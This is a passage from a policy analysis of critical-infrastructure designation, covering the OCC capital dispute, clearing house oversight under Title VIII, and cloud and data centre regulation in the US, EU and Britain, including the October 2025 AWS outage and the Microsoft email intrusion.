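The clearest case of established firms using safety rules to their own advantage involved OCC. In 2014 it decided that its $25 million of capital was far too little to cover business, operational and pension risks. It wanted another $222 million at once and $117 million on call, separate from the billions that protect it against members' defaults. The SEC had just proposed tougher standards for clearing houses, so OCC had good reason to raise money.

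The dispute was over who would provide the capital and what they would get for it. Twelve exchanges sent their options trades to OCC, and five of them owned it. Under the plan, those five would put up the capital and receive dividends from the fees OCC collected. OCC had previously refunded all surplus fees to its clearing members, but about half the surplus would now go to the owners. The seven other exchanges, which competed with the owners, could not contribute capital or earn dividends.

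SEC staff approved the plan in March 2015, and the commissioners approved it in February 2016. Two rival exchanges, a clearing member and the large trading firm Susquehanna challenged it in court, arguing that it turned a public utility into a profit-seeking monopoly. When judges refused to suspend the plan during the case, OCC (2016) said the decision showed the "compelling public interest" that the plan served.

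In *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the federal appeals court in Washington sent the plan back to the SEC in August 2017. Garland (2017) wrote for the court that on the dividends "the SEC took OCC's word for it". The SEC had relied on OCC's account of advice from outside experts, apparently without knowing who they were or seeing their analysis. It also relied on what it described as arm's-length bargaining on OCC's board, although the owners could veto some proposals, the rival exchanges had no seats, and only four of the nine directors representing clearing members had voted for the plan.

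The court did not decide whether the dividends were excessive, and it left the plan running while the SEC reconsidered it. The SEC rejected the plan in February 2019. It found too little evidence that OCC had followed its own rules, which required it to tell the other exchanges promptly about matters its chairman considered competitively significant. The SEC also could not tell whether the plan harmed competition. OCC then unwound the plan and built up its capital from fees, under a policy the SEC approved in January 2020.

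OCC had a monopoly before its designation, and its owners might have tried something similar without Title VIII. But the case shows how a sound safety requirement can become a source of private profit when the regulator does not check the details. The FCC accepted phone companies' own account of their security in much the same way. Here, though, a statute required the SEC to make its own findings, and competitors with money at stake could take the agency to court. Even so, the plan stayed in force for about four years.

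### The moral hazard argument

Critics of Title VIII argue that the prospect of central bank credit creates moral hazard, making clearing houses and the firms that deal with them less careful. To win business, owners might set margins too low, members might pay less attention to the risks, and lenders might assume that the government would never let a designated firm fail. The Dodd-Frank Act also pushes more trades into clearing houses, so any rescue could be enormous. In June 2017 the House passed a bill that would have repealed Title VIII, but the Senate did not take it up.

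Clearing house owners have limited money at stake. At the end of 2011, CME had committed $300 million of its own capital to its default funds, while its members were required to contribute $4.5 billion. Large banks, which supply much of the members' money, have since pressed clearing houses to risk more of their own capital.

Defenders reply that the law makes emergency credit hard to get. The Federal Reserve can lend only "in unusual or exigent circumstances", after its board has consulted the Treasury secretary and approved the loan by majority vote. The clearing house must also show it cannot get adequate credit from banks. The loan must be secured by collateral, so it can help a firm that is short of cash but is not meant to cover losses. Members would normally lose their contributions to the default fund well before the public lost anything, which gives them a reason to watch how the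 clearing house is run.

They can also argue that a law refusing access would not be believed in a crisis. If the only clearing house for Treasury securities were about to close, any government would be under great pressure to save it. Title VIII at least imposes supervision before that happens.

FICC's history supports the defenders on this point, since the prospect of central bank credit did not make regulators tolerate its shortage of ready cash. In 2011 its largest exposure to a single member reached $111 billion, while the liquid resources of its government securities division averaged $10.6 billion. It had no committed credit lines and planned to raise cash by borrowing against the securities a failed member should have received, which might have been impossible in a panic. The SEC later adopted stricter standards on ready cash, and since 2018 FICC's members have had to commit in advance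 to lend to it if a large member fails.

No designated firm is publicly known to have drawn on emergency credit under Title VIII. This is weak evidence against moral hazard, because a firm can take too much risk for years before anything goes wrong. Comparing margin levels for the same products at designated and undesignated clearing houses would give better evidence, but differences in members and national rules would complicate the comparison.

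### Capital, recovery times and March 2020

Designation probably did more for financial strength than for cybersecurity. The standards adopted after 2012 require firms to hold capital against general business losses, plan for their own recovery or closure, and keep enough resources to survive the failure of their largest member or, for some firms, their two largest. Some of these reserves had been thin, such as OCC's, which were $25 million before it increased them.

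In 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, the SEC and bank regulators asked the most important clearing firms to aim to resume work within two hours of a disruption. Title VIII helped turn that goal into a binding requirement. The CFTC set a two-hour target for the clearing houses the Council had designated and gave others until the next business day. Many of the cyber rules apply more widely. The CFTC's 2016 rules on testing for weaknesses and simulating attacks cover every clearing house registered with it, and a 2014 SEC rule covers securities exchanges as well as clearing houses.

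The two-hour target covers clearing but not trading, so CME's status did not protect traders when a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on its markets for more than ten hours on 27 November 2025. Another company owned the data centre, which shows why Title VIII lets supervisors examine outside suppliers. Some members of Congress have proposed going further by designating cloud firms under the same law.

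The clearing houses faced their hardest test in March 2020, when the pandemic caused extreme swings in prices, and they kept operating. When Ronin Capital, a Chicago trading firm, could not meet its obligations at CME, CME auctioned the firm's positions without using other members' money. This was a good result, but the Federal Reserve also helped members pay what they owed by buying hundreds of billions of dollars of Treasury securities and lending to dealers.

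A clearing house protects itself by asking for more margin when prices swing, but this can worsen a crisis for other firms. International regulators later estimated that margin requirements at clearing houses worldwide rose by about $300 billion during the turmoil. Members had to find that cash when it was scarcest, and some sold assets to do it. Title VIII's standards focus mainly on the survival of the clearing house, although regulators have since asked for margin models that react less sharply.

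Supervisors have also found serious failings. In September 2019 OCC agreed to pay $20 million to the SEC and CFTC over weaknesses in its risk management and information security, and for changing important risk policies without SEC approval. FICC paid $8 million in 2021 over its risk management, and OCC paid another $22 million in 2023 for failing to follow its own rules on stress tests. These penalties show that the firms did not always meet the standards and that regulators enforced them. Telephone companies face no comparable enforcement, as their regulator has not set such standards.

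### What outsiders can see

The SEC named OCC and described its failures, including in information security. When a power company breaks a security standard, the electricity regulators now keep both its name and the details confidential. Financial firms also face sophisticated attackers, and there is no public sign that naming OCC helped an attacker. The comparison is imperfect because the SEC's orders deal more with policies than with particular flaws, but it weakens the case for hiding the names of power companies.

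International standards, which American regulators have written into their rules, call for clearing houses to describe publicly how they manage their risks and to publish regular figures on their margin, default funds and stress tests. Securities clearing houses must also publish proposed rule changes for comment, which is how OCC's competitors were able to challenge its plan.

Title VIII exempts supervisory material from public records requests, so outsiders usually learn about a weakness found by examiners only if it leads to a penalty. The Council left confidential data out of its published reasons for designating the eight firms, and it gave many of the figures for CME only as "in the billions of U.S. dollars". When the SEC reconsidered OCC's plan, it agreed to keep much of OCC's financial evidence private, though opponents could read it under a confidentiality agreement.

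Customers may also be unable to see a clearing house's demands on their broker. On 28 January 2021, during the frenzy over shares in GameStop, a video game retailer, NSCC asked the broker Robinhood for about $3 billion. Robinhood stopped its customers from buying several popular shares. NSCC used a power in its rules to waive more than $2 billion of the demand that morning. The rules were public, but customers could not know why Robinhood had acted until it explained, and many suspected that hedge funds were behind the restrictions.

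Title VIII has had less effect on the sharing of information about cyber threats. The finance sector's sharing centre, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999, the year after President Clinton asked industries to set up such centres, and it relies mainly on members' fees. In 2016 eight large banks founded a smaller centre to analyse threats to the most important systems and work more closely with the government. A clearing house does not need the designation to join either centre, and a designated one must answer its supervisor's questions whether or not it shares anything voluntarily.

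## Cloud providers: regulated through their customers

Federal supervisors oversee the reliability of clearing houses, but mostly not that of the cloud providers whose computers the clearing houses rent. Cloud providers sell computing power, storage and software over the internet, and banks, airlines and government departments now run much of their work on a few providers' machines. Regulators have usually overseen these providers indirectly, by making customers such as banks responsible for the suppliers they choose. The European Union and Britain have recently gone further and designated the providers that matter most to finance. The United States has considered designating providers several times but has not done so.

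### The outage of October 2025

Most companies find it cheaper to rent computers than to run their own data centres, and the biggest providers can spread the cost of equipment and specialists over many customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google together have 63 per cent of the market, according to Montgomery. Customers tend to build their software around one provider's services, which makes it expensive to leave. Providers also build their own services on top of one another, so a fault in one service can spread to many.

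That happened on the night of 19 October 2025 in AWS's Northern Virginia region, one of the groups of data centres from which it serves customers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains the cause. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Software finds its address through the domain name system, the internet's directory, and AWS updates DynamoDB's entries there automatically. One program writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three independent copies of another program carry out the plans.

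One of those copies was running unusually slowly that night. It applied an old plan over a newer one just as another copy was deleting old plans, and the deletion removed every address for the database in that region. The automatic system could not repair the empty entry, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

They restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers gradually lost its connections to them. It then tried to restore them all at once and became overloaded. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and customers had trouble starting new virtual machines until late the next morning. A backlog in setting up network connections then caused false alarms in a service that distributes traffic, so the service took working equipment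 out of use.

In every region of the world, customers of one AWS data service lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half, because the service checked their details through Virginia. Customers also could not open support cases for nearly three hours. Montgomery lists Venmo, Coinbase, Snapchat, Delta, AT&T, Signal, Zoom and some global banks among the companies affected. In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank and users of the tax authority's website also had trouble.

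Montgomery told Congress that the outage may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated much lower insured losses, between $38 million and $581 million, probably in part because many policies pay only after several hours of interruption.

He also called the cause a simple misconfiguration, but AWS describes a rare timing flaw in software that it ran in three separate places for safety. Two of those copies interfered with each other, so a rule requiring spare copies would not have prevented the failure. A supervisor might more plausibly have asked whether AWS had rehearsed recovering its server-management system, since the lack of a procedure made the outage longer.

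Physical attacks can also take down cloud services. Iran struck two AWS data centres in the Middle East with drones in March 2026, and Montgomery says the second strike left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi without transport, food delivery and financial services that relied on AWS.

US law did not require AWS to publish its account of the October outage. The company promises a public summary after any incident with "broad and significant customer impact" and keeps each one online for at least five years, but it decides which incidents qualify and what each summary includes.

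### A sector without a status

Cloud computing in the United States falls within the information technology sector, and cloud firms have no designation of their own. Montgomery points out that cloud infrastructure and data centres also belong partly to the communications sector. A joint supply chain task force connected the two sectors, but its meetings stalled after CIPAC closed, and it expired in January 2026.

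The big cloud providers work with officials even though cloud has no separate critical infrastructure status. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft were among the first companies to join the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in August 2021 to plan defenses with industry against major attacks.

The government could have singled out individual technology firms in February 2013, when President Obama signed Executive Order 13636. He told DHS to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national damage. DHS was to notify the owners confidentially, and they could ask it to reconsider. The order barred DHS from listing any "commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services".

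The order gives no reason for the exclusion, but the technology industry had lobbied for it during the previous year's debate on cybersecurity legislation, and the main Senate bill contained similar wording. Software makers argued that the owner of a power station should answer for its security, whatever software the owner buys. Phone companies, which were not excluded, thought this left a gap. Marcus Sachs, then Verizon's vice-president for national security policy, told Bloomberg in 2013 that email was plainly critical.

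The exclusion may not have covered cloud computing. Renting servers to a bank is not a consumer service, and it is not obviously a "product" either. Since the list is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how DHS interpreted the exclusion.

The next attempt came from Congress. In July 2019 Capital One disclosed that a former AWS employee had exploited a mistake in how the bank had set up its systems and copied data on about 100 million Americans that the bank stored with AWS. In August two Democratic representatives, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, wrote to Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who chaired the Financial Stability Oversight Council. They asked the Council to consider designating the leading cloud providers as systemically important under Title VIII, the law that covers clearing houses, because banks depended on a few of them and could not easily replace them.

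The Council did not designate any cloud providers. The representatives had a good point about dependence, but Title VIII was a poor fit, because a company that rents computers to a clearing house does not clear or settle anything. The customer, Capital One, paid the penalty for the breach, an $80 million fine from its main regulator in 2020.

A 1962 law lets bank regulators directly examine work that other companies do for banks. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an AWS site in Virginia that April. But the law does not give the providers a standing supervisor or rules of their own, and the examiners' findings are confidential.

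Treasury returned to the subject in February 2023 with a report on financial firms' use of the cloud. It found that banks often could not get enough information from providers to judge the risks, and that smaller banks had little bargaining power over contracts. Treasury also worried that an incident at one dominant provider could affect many firms. The report imposed no requirements and did not call for designation. Instead, Treasury set up a steering group of regulators and bank executives, and in July 2024 the group and the finance sector council published guides on contracts, monitoring and shared terminology. The guides may help small banks ask better questions, though providers are not required to answer them.

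### The Microsoft email intrusion

The toughest public scrutiny of an American cloud company came from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Trump administration later closed during the board's Salt Typhoon inquiry. The board examined a breach in May and June 2023, when hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

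They used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a login is genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years earlier. It was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written their own alert using detailed activity logs, which Microsoft supplied only with its more expensive subscriptions. In July 2023, after pressure from CISA, Microsoft agreed to give the logs to more customers at no extra charge. Microsoft made this useful change without a designation or a review.

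In its April 2024 report, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the process helped to cause a large outage, and had no automatic system to replace them. The board found that other big cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked. It also pressed Microsoft about a September 2023 blog post in which the company had said the hackers probably got the key from a crash report. Microsoft had found no evidence of this but corrected the post only in March 2024, shortly before the board finished.

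In May 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to its security goals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. That September Microsoft said it had moved its signing keys into protected hardware that replaces them automatically, which addresses the failure that allowed the 2023 intrusion.

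The review was only partly responsible for this. Microsoft had started its security programme in November 2023, and it was also under pressure over a separate Russian intrusion into its executives' email. But the corrected blog post and the unflattering comparison with rivals came directly from the board's work, and Microsoft would probably not have told customers about either. The board did this without the power to compel evidence or order repairs, although Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to cooperate with a government that buys so much from it.

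The board's influence depended on publicity and did not last. The board has not existed since early 2025, so it cannot check whether the promised changes happened. In July 2025 Chinese hackers broke into customers' servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after Microsoft's first fix proved incomplete. Customers ran these servers themselves, outside Microsoft's cloud, so the episode is weak evidence about the signing keys, but it does suggest that one critical report had not settled the wider problem.

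### How the EU designates a provider

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Most of it concerns how financial firms manage their own technology. One part creates a system for overseeing the suppliers that many of them share, under the three EU authorities that coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets. A supplier becomes "critical" in these stages:

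1. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and national regulators pass the information on each year.
2. The three authorities assess each supplier on four criteria: the effect on finance if it failed on a large scale, the importance of the firms relying on it, how far they use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.
3. The authorities notify a supplier that appears critical. It has six weeks to respond with its own arguments.
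4. If they go ahead, one of the three becomes its "Lead Overseer". This is the authority responsible for the customers with the largest share of assets.
5. Oversight starts within a month, and the supplier has to tell its financial customers about the designation.

The assessment also covers indirect reliance, so a company that serves banks only as another supplier's subcontractor can still be designated. Suppliers that the authorities leave off the list can apply to join it. A designated supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms are no longer allowed to use it.

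The *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, names the 19 suppliers that the authorities designated in November 2025. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on it, but most are not cloud companies in the usual sense. The others include two data centre operators (Equinix and InterXion), telecoms companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, outsourcing and consulting firms such as Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services, and the financial data businesses of Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, wrote that the list mostly confirmed what capital markets firms expected.

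Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the method as prescriptive. That makes the choices easier to defend, but the registers record what financial firms buy, so the method may be weaker at spotting companies that matter to the internet as a whole. The list that the authorities published on 18 November 2025 did not include Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites. An outage at Cloudflare that day disrupted X, ChatGPT and many other sites.

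### What European supervisors can demand

The Lead Overseer can require documents, question staff and inspect premises. It can also recommend changes on matters such as software updates, encryption and contract terms. In some circumstances it can ask a provider not to hire a particular kind of subcontractor outside the EU. The provider pays for this oversight through fees in proportion to its turnover.

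A provider that refuses to hand over information or submit to an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with sales of €50 billion a year, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day and €250 million in total, or 0.5 per cent of its annual sales.

The penalties do not apply to a provider that rejects a recommendation. A provider has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. The Lead Overseer normally has to publicly name a provider whose explanation it finds inadequate. National regulators then tell banks about the risk, and can order a bank that ignores it to suspend or end its use of the service. Even after designating a provider, the EU therefore enforces mainly through the provider's customers.

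The order to leave may be hard to use. Supervisors choose providers partly because they are difficult to replace, and the harder a provider is to replace, the more an order to leave would hurt the banks it is meant to protect. DORA requires regulators to consider this risk and give banks time to move. A provider with many dependent customers probably knows this. The threat is more believable for a single service, such as one data tool, than for a bank's whole cloud contract, and DORA allows partial suspensions.

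The Lead Overseer's powers are also limited outside the EU, where it can inspect a site only if the provider consents and the country concerned does not object. If it cannot inspect the site, it works from the documents it has.

The public will see some of this. The EU publishes the list of providers, whereas DHS keeps its 2013 list confidential. The authorities must also disclose daily penalties unless disclosure would seriously endanger markets or cause disproportionate damage. Recommendations generally go only to the provider and financial regulators, and banks learn of the risks that concern them.

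DORA also requires financial firms to report serious technology failures. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, about a third of which crossed borders. Only 10 per cent were cybersecurity incidents. A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* reports that nearly a third started with a failure at an outside supplier. The designations came late in the year, so these figures are mainly a baseline. If oversight works, incidents starting at the 19 designated suppliers should fall relative to those starting at other suppliers, and the authorities could publish that comparison.

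### Britain's nine firms

Britain created a similar regime in a 2023 law, separate from its designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no one for the first eighteen months. Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to the Treasury on the day of the AWS outage to ask why it had not designated Amazon. In January 2026 her committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

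The Treasury designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July 2026 (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November it added BlackRock, whose Aladdin software many investors use, and Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply data and payments technology. This brought the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is mainly a developer of AI models, although Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to them.

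| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three EU financial authorities | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice |
| Designated | 19 on the first list, November 2025 | 9 by late November 2026 |
| Test | Four criteria, using registers of contracts | Whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence |
| Main tool | Recommendations, with penalties for obstruction | Binding rules on the provider |
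| Last resort | Order financial firms to stop using the service | Bar the provider from supplying financial firms |

The main difference is that British regulators can make rules for the providers themselves. Designated companies must follow six broad principles, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares to those that bind British financial firms. They must also test how they would cope with severe disruption, assess themselves each year, and report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers. A provider would now have to explain an outage like AWS's if it hit the services that Britain considers systemic. Oversight covers only those services, and the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* stresses that banks remain responsible for their suppliers.

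The regulators have yet to decide how to recover the cost of overseeing cloud providers. They are consulting on fees until 19 January 2027 and requesting income figures from designated companies and others that may be designated next, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). In the earlier consultation on the rules, providers wanted to limit their compliance costs, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information from providers.

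The British and EU systems overlap a great deal. Four of the nine British designations cover the same legal entities as the EU list, including AWS's Luxembourg company and Microsoft's Irish one. In January 2026 the two sides signed an agreement to coordinate, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). Coordination could spare the companies duplicate work and help British supervisors, who have much less market power than the EU to use against a provider that resists.

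### Do the rules favour the largest providers?

One worry is that designation becomes a mark of quality. A cautious bank may prefer a provider that supervisors already examine, and a large provider can afford the lawyers and auditors that compliance takes. AWS offers banks specialists, guides and audit certificates to help them meet their obligations under DORA, according to Vennekotter, its head of regulatory assurance for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A small competitor has to produce much of the same material for far fewer customers. DORA's rules on contracts, such as audit rights and exit plans, apply to suppliers that serve critical functions even if they are not designated.

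British regulators saw a risk that designation would be mistaken for a mark of quality, so their 2024 rules forbid a provider to suggest that being designated means the regulators have approved or endorsed it. The EU lets companies volunteer for designation, which makes sense only if some of them might see an advantage in it.

The providers' own behaviour suggests that designation is not an advantage to them. The technology industry fought to stay off the 2013 list, and providers told British regulators that they wanted lower costs. The designated companies publicly welcomed the British regime in 2026, but several of those statements appeared in the government's press release, where a complaint was unlikely. Designation gives cloud providers none of the financial privileges that clearing houses received, such as accounts at the central bank. The heaviest duties, including inspections and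 oversight fees, fall only on the designated companies, so smaller rivals avoid them.

Some of the European supervisors' powers could weaken the largest providers' hold on their customers. Supervisors must assess whether banks can move their data and software elsewhere, and can recommend changing contract terms that make a single point of failure more likely. From January 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud providers. If supervisors press these points, banks could credibly threaten to leave.

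It is too early to measure the effect of designation, and the cloud market was concentrated long before any of these regimes existed. Britain's competition regulator concluded in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on basic cloud services, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. Designation cannot have caused this, since the EU had not yet published its list of designated providers. Technical differences between services and the cost of moving data are better explanations.

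The effect on smaller providers that want to sell to banks deserves more attention than the effect on the big three. The contract rules raise the cost of winning a first bank as a customer, whereas AWS already has hundreds. Supervisors could check for this effect in the registers that banks file under DORA, which list their suppliers. A decline in small suppliers there would support the complaint about entrenchment, though banks might also be dropping them because they were unreliable.

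The Microsoft review put a different kind of pressure on an established firm by giving its customers a reason to switch. Soon after the board's report, Google began promoting its own office software to them as a safer alternative. A confidential recommendation to a provider would not give customers that reason, but the firm best placed to benefit from the published criticism was another very large company.

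## Data centres in Britain and Australia

The British and European regimes for cloud providers cover the services that financial firms depend on, but not most of what happens in data centres, the buildings full of computers that run cloud services, hospital records and AI models. Britain designated the data centre industry as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, almost three years after Australia put companies that store or process data under its critical infrastructure law.

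The data centre designations in Britain and Australia are the closest precedents for designating AI facilities. Australia's parliament imposed legal duties on the new sector from the start, whereas British ministers announced the status first, and Parliament was still debating the duties more than two years later.

### What ministers promised in 2024

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the designation of data centres in Britain on 12 September 2024. It was the country's first since space and defence in 2015, according to the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*. The designation also covers the cloud operators that use the buildings, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A minister told MPs that data centres had formally become a subsector of communications, in a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2025).

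Kyle's department promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats to the industry. The team would give operators priority access to security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and coordinate the emergency services in a crisis. If hackers attacked a data centre holding patient records, for example, the government would step in to make sure hospitals had contingency plans. The House of Commons Library, which briefs MPs, also lists an exemption for critical sites from the planned power cuts that grid operators impose when electricity runs short. This exemption is valuable to data centres, but it leaves other customers to bear more of the cuts.

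The status itself imposed no duties. The government said it would deter cyber criminals but did not explain how. The law firm Mishcon de Raya called the claim that the move would protect data centres from cyberattacks "somewhat optimistic", the Library reports. UK Parliament's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK*, the web page of a committee inquiry, describes the status as offering data centres more legal protections. This can mislead, because the benefits that the Library lists are practical ones. The government had already given critical status to some sites holding sensitive data, case by case, so the announcement mattered most to ordinary commercial operators.

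The industry welcomed the designation. The operator Equinix said it had "played an important role" in the consultation that led to the status. The trade association techUK called the decision pivotal, though six months earlier it had opposed a plan for binding rules, telling the government that operators were "adequately addressing risks" through existing regulation and their contracts with customers. American phone companies took a similar position after the Salt Typhoon hacks. But techUK has admitted that operators vary widely in how seriously they take industry standards, and that for some the process looks like a formality.

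The government does not appear to have published any account of how often the new team has helped an operator, or in what way.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers wanted to impose binding duties on data centres before the designation. The previous government consulted on a registration scheme, security duties and incident reporting in December 2023, nine months before Kyle's announcement. The designation may still have made such duties easier to justify.

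The present government introduced its version on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill would add data centres to 2018 regulations that already cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise data centres.

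Size decides which sites are covered. A data centre would come under the rules if the power supply to its installed computers in normal operation is at least 1 megawatt. The threshold is 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" data centre, which serves only its owner. The government estimated in April 2025 that the rules would reach 182 commercial sites run by 64 operators. According to UK government's *Data centres*, a factsheet updated in March 2026, these operators would have to:

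- register with Ofcom within three months of coming under the regime;
- take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks and keep the service running;
- report significant incidents, including ones that could have had a serious effect but did not;
- answer Ofcom's requests for information and let its inspectors in.

An operator would have to send a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that it would also have to warn customers likely to have been harmed and keep them informed as the incident develops. This would be new for the industry, since a hospital or retailer that rents space in a data centre has mostly depended on its contract to learn what went wrong.

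Serious breaches could bring a fine of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of £1 billion, the maximum would be £40 million. Ofcom could also impose daily fines until the company fixed the problem.

A site's capacity in megawatts is easy to check but is a poor measure of its importance. The factsheet's main example is the failure of two data centres serving an NHS trust during the heatwave of July 2022, which took down most clinical systems at three hospitals. The trust ran those data centres itself, and they were almost certainly far below 10 megawatts, so the new duties would probably not have applied to them, although the 2018 regulations already covered the trust as a health provider. *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron, an independent member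 of the House of Lords, that would let Ofcom add a site of any size if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life.

In the same list, Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, wanted to remove near misses from the definition of a data centre incident. This would have reduced paperwork for operators, but Ofcom would have lost its best source of early warnings. In a committee debate that February, a minister defended the size thresholds as a way to catch the most damaging failures without burdening small operators, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

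Ten operators take 80 per cent of the industry's revenue and control two thirds of its working capacity. As with cloud providers, compliance would cost smaller rivals proportionately more, but the sums look modest. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* (June 2026) puts the total cost at under £150 million a year across every sector the Bill covers, though regulators will also be able to recover their own costs from the firms they oversee.

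The bill is close to becoming law. Peers defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cybersecurity. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, also reports that a Lords committee found the bill's scope limited. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Even after it passes, the data centre duties will not apply until ministers bring them into force through regulations, following a consultation and a period for companies to adjust.

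AI entered the debate late. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

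### Planning disputes

So far the British status has been most visible in arguments over where to build data centres. On the day the government introduced the bill, a minister cited the 2024 designation to MPs in support of a different measure, which lets developers opt into the national planning system for major infrastructure. Under that system a cabinet minister, instead of the local council, decides the application. Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate* (2025) records the same argument in the Lords six days later. Developers can already use this route, but operators' security duties do not yet apply.

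The law firm Travers Smith tells developers in *Planning Data Centres in the UK* that the framing of data centres as critical infrastructure matters when a project faces opposition, because decision-makers must weigh local concerns against clear statements of national need. The firm does not suggest that the status decides a case. Planning policy in England separately requires councils to give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres, according to the Commons Library briefing *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). Ministers began consulting on planning reform for such projects in July 2024, two months before the designation, so they would probably have eased the rules without it.

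The government linked the status to a particular project, a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire. Its press release welcomed the proposal and quoted Kyle calling the investment a vote of confidence in his plans. The council was still considering the application, and granted permission the following January. The government said the project would create more than 700 local jobs and support 13,740 more across the country. Residents have reason to be wary of the larger figure, because Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland, with up to ten data centres, is expected to create 400 permanent jobs on site.

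Councils and campaigners have opposed some projects, and critical status has not protected a flawed planning approval from legal challenge. In 2025 Angela Rayner, then the cabinet minister responsible for planning, approved a data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire that the local council had refused. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the approval in court. In January 2026 the government conceded that the permission should not stand because it had made errors in handling the project's environmental effects.

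Global Action Plan gave evidence to MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee that June, alongside techUK and the chief executive of the data centre company nLighten (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The committee is looking at whether planning authorities will take account of the industry's environmental impact. Data centres use about 2.5 per cent of Britain's electricity, and their consumption may rise fourfold by 2030.

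In October 2026, two years after the designation and amid growing local opposition, the government published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant. Developers of "strategic" projects that meet its tests on environmental standards and local benefits can get help connecting faster to the electricity grid. An "exceptionally strategic" site may run its own generators, such as gas turbines, while it waits for a connection. Access to the grid is one of the developers' biggest problems, so the covenant gives them a stronger reason to satisfy residents than critical status did.

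No one can yet say whether British data centres have become more secure. The Library found no data on the resilience of British sites in 2025. The nearest substitute was a 2023 worldwide survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, in which 60 per cent of operators reported an outage in the previous three years. About 14 per cent of those outages had serious or severe effects. Ofcom's incident reports should eventually provide a British baseline, but it will begin after the designation, too late for a proper comparison with earlier years.

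### Australia's data storage or processing sector

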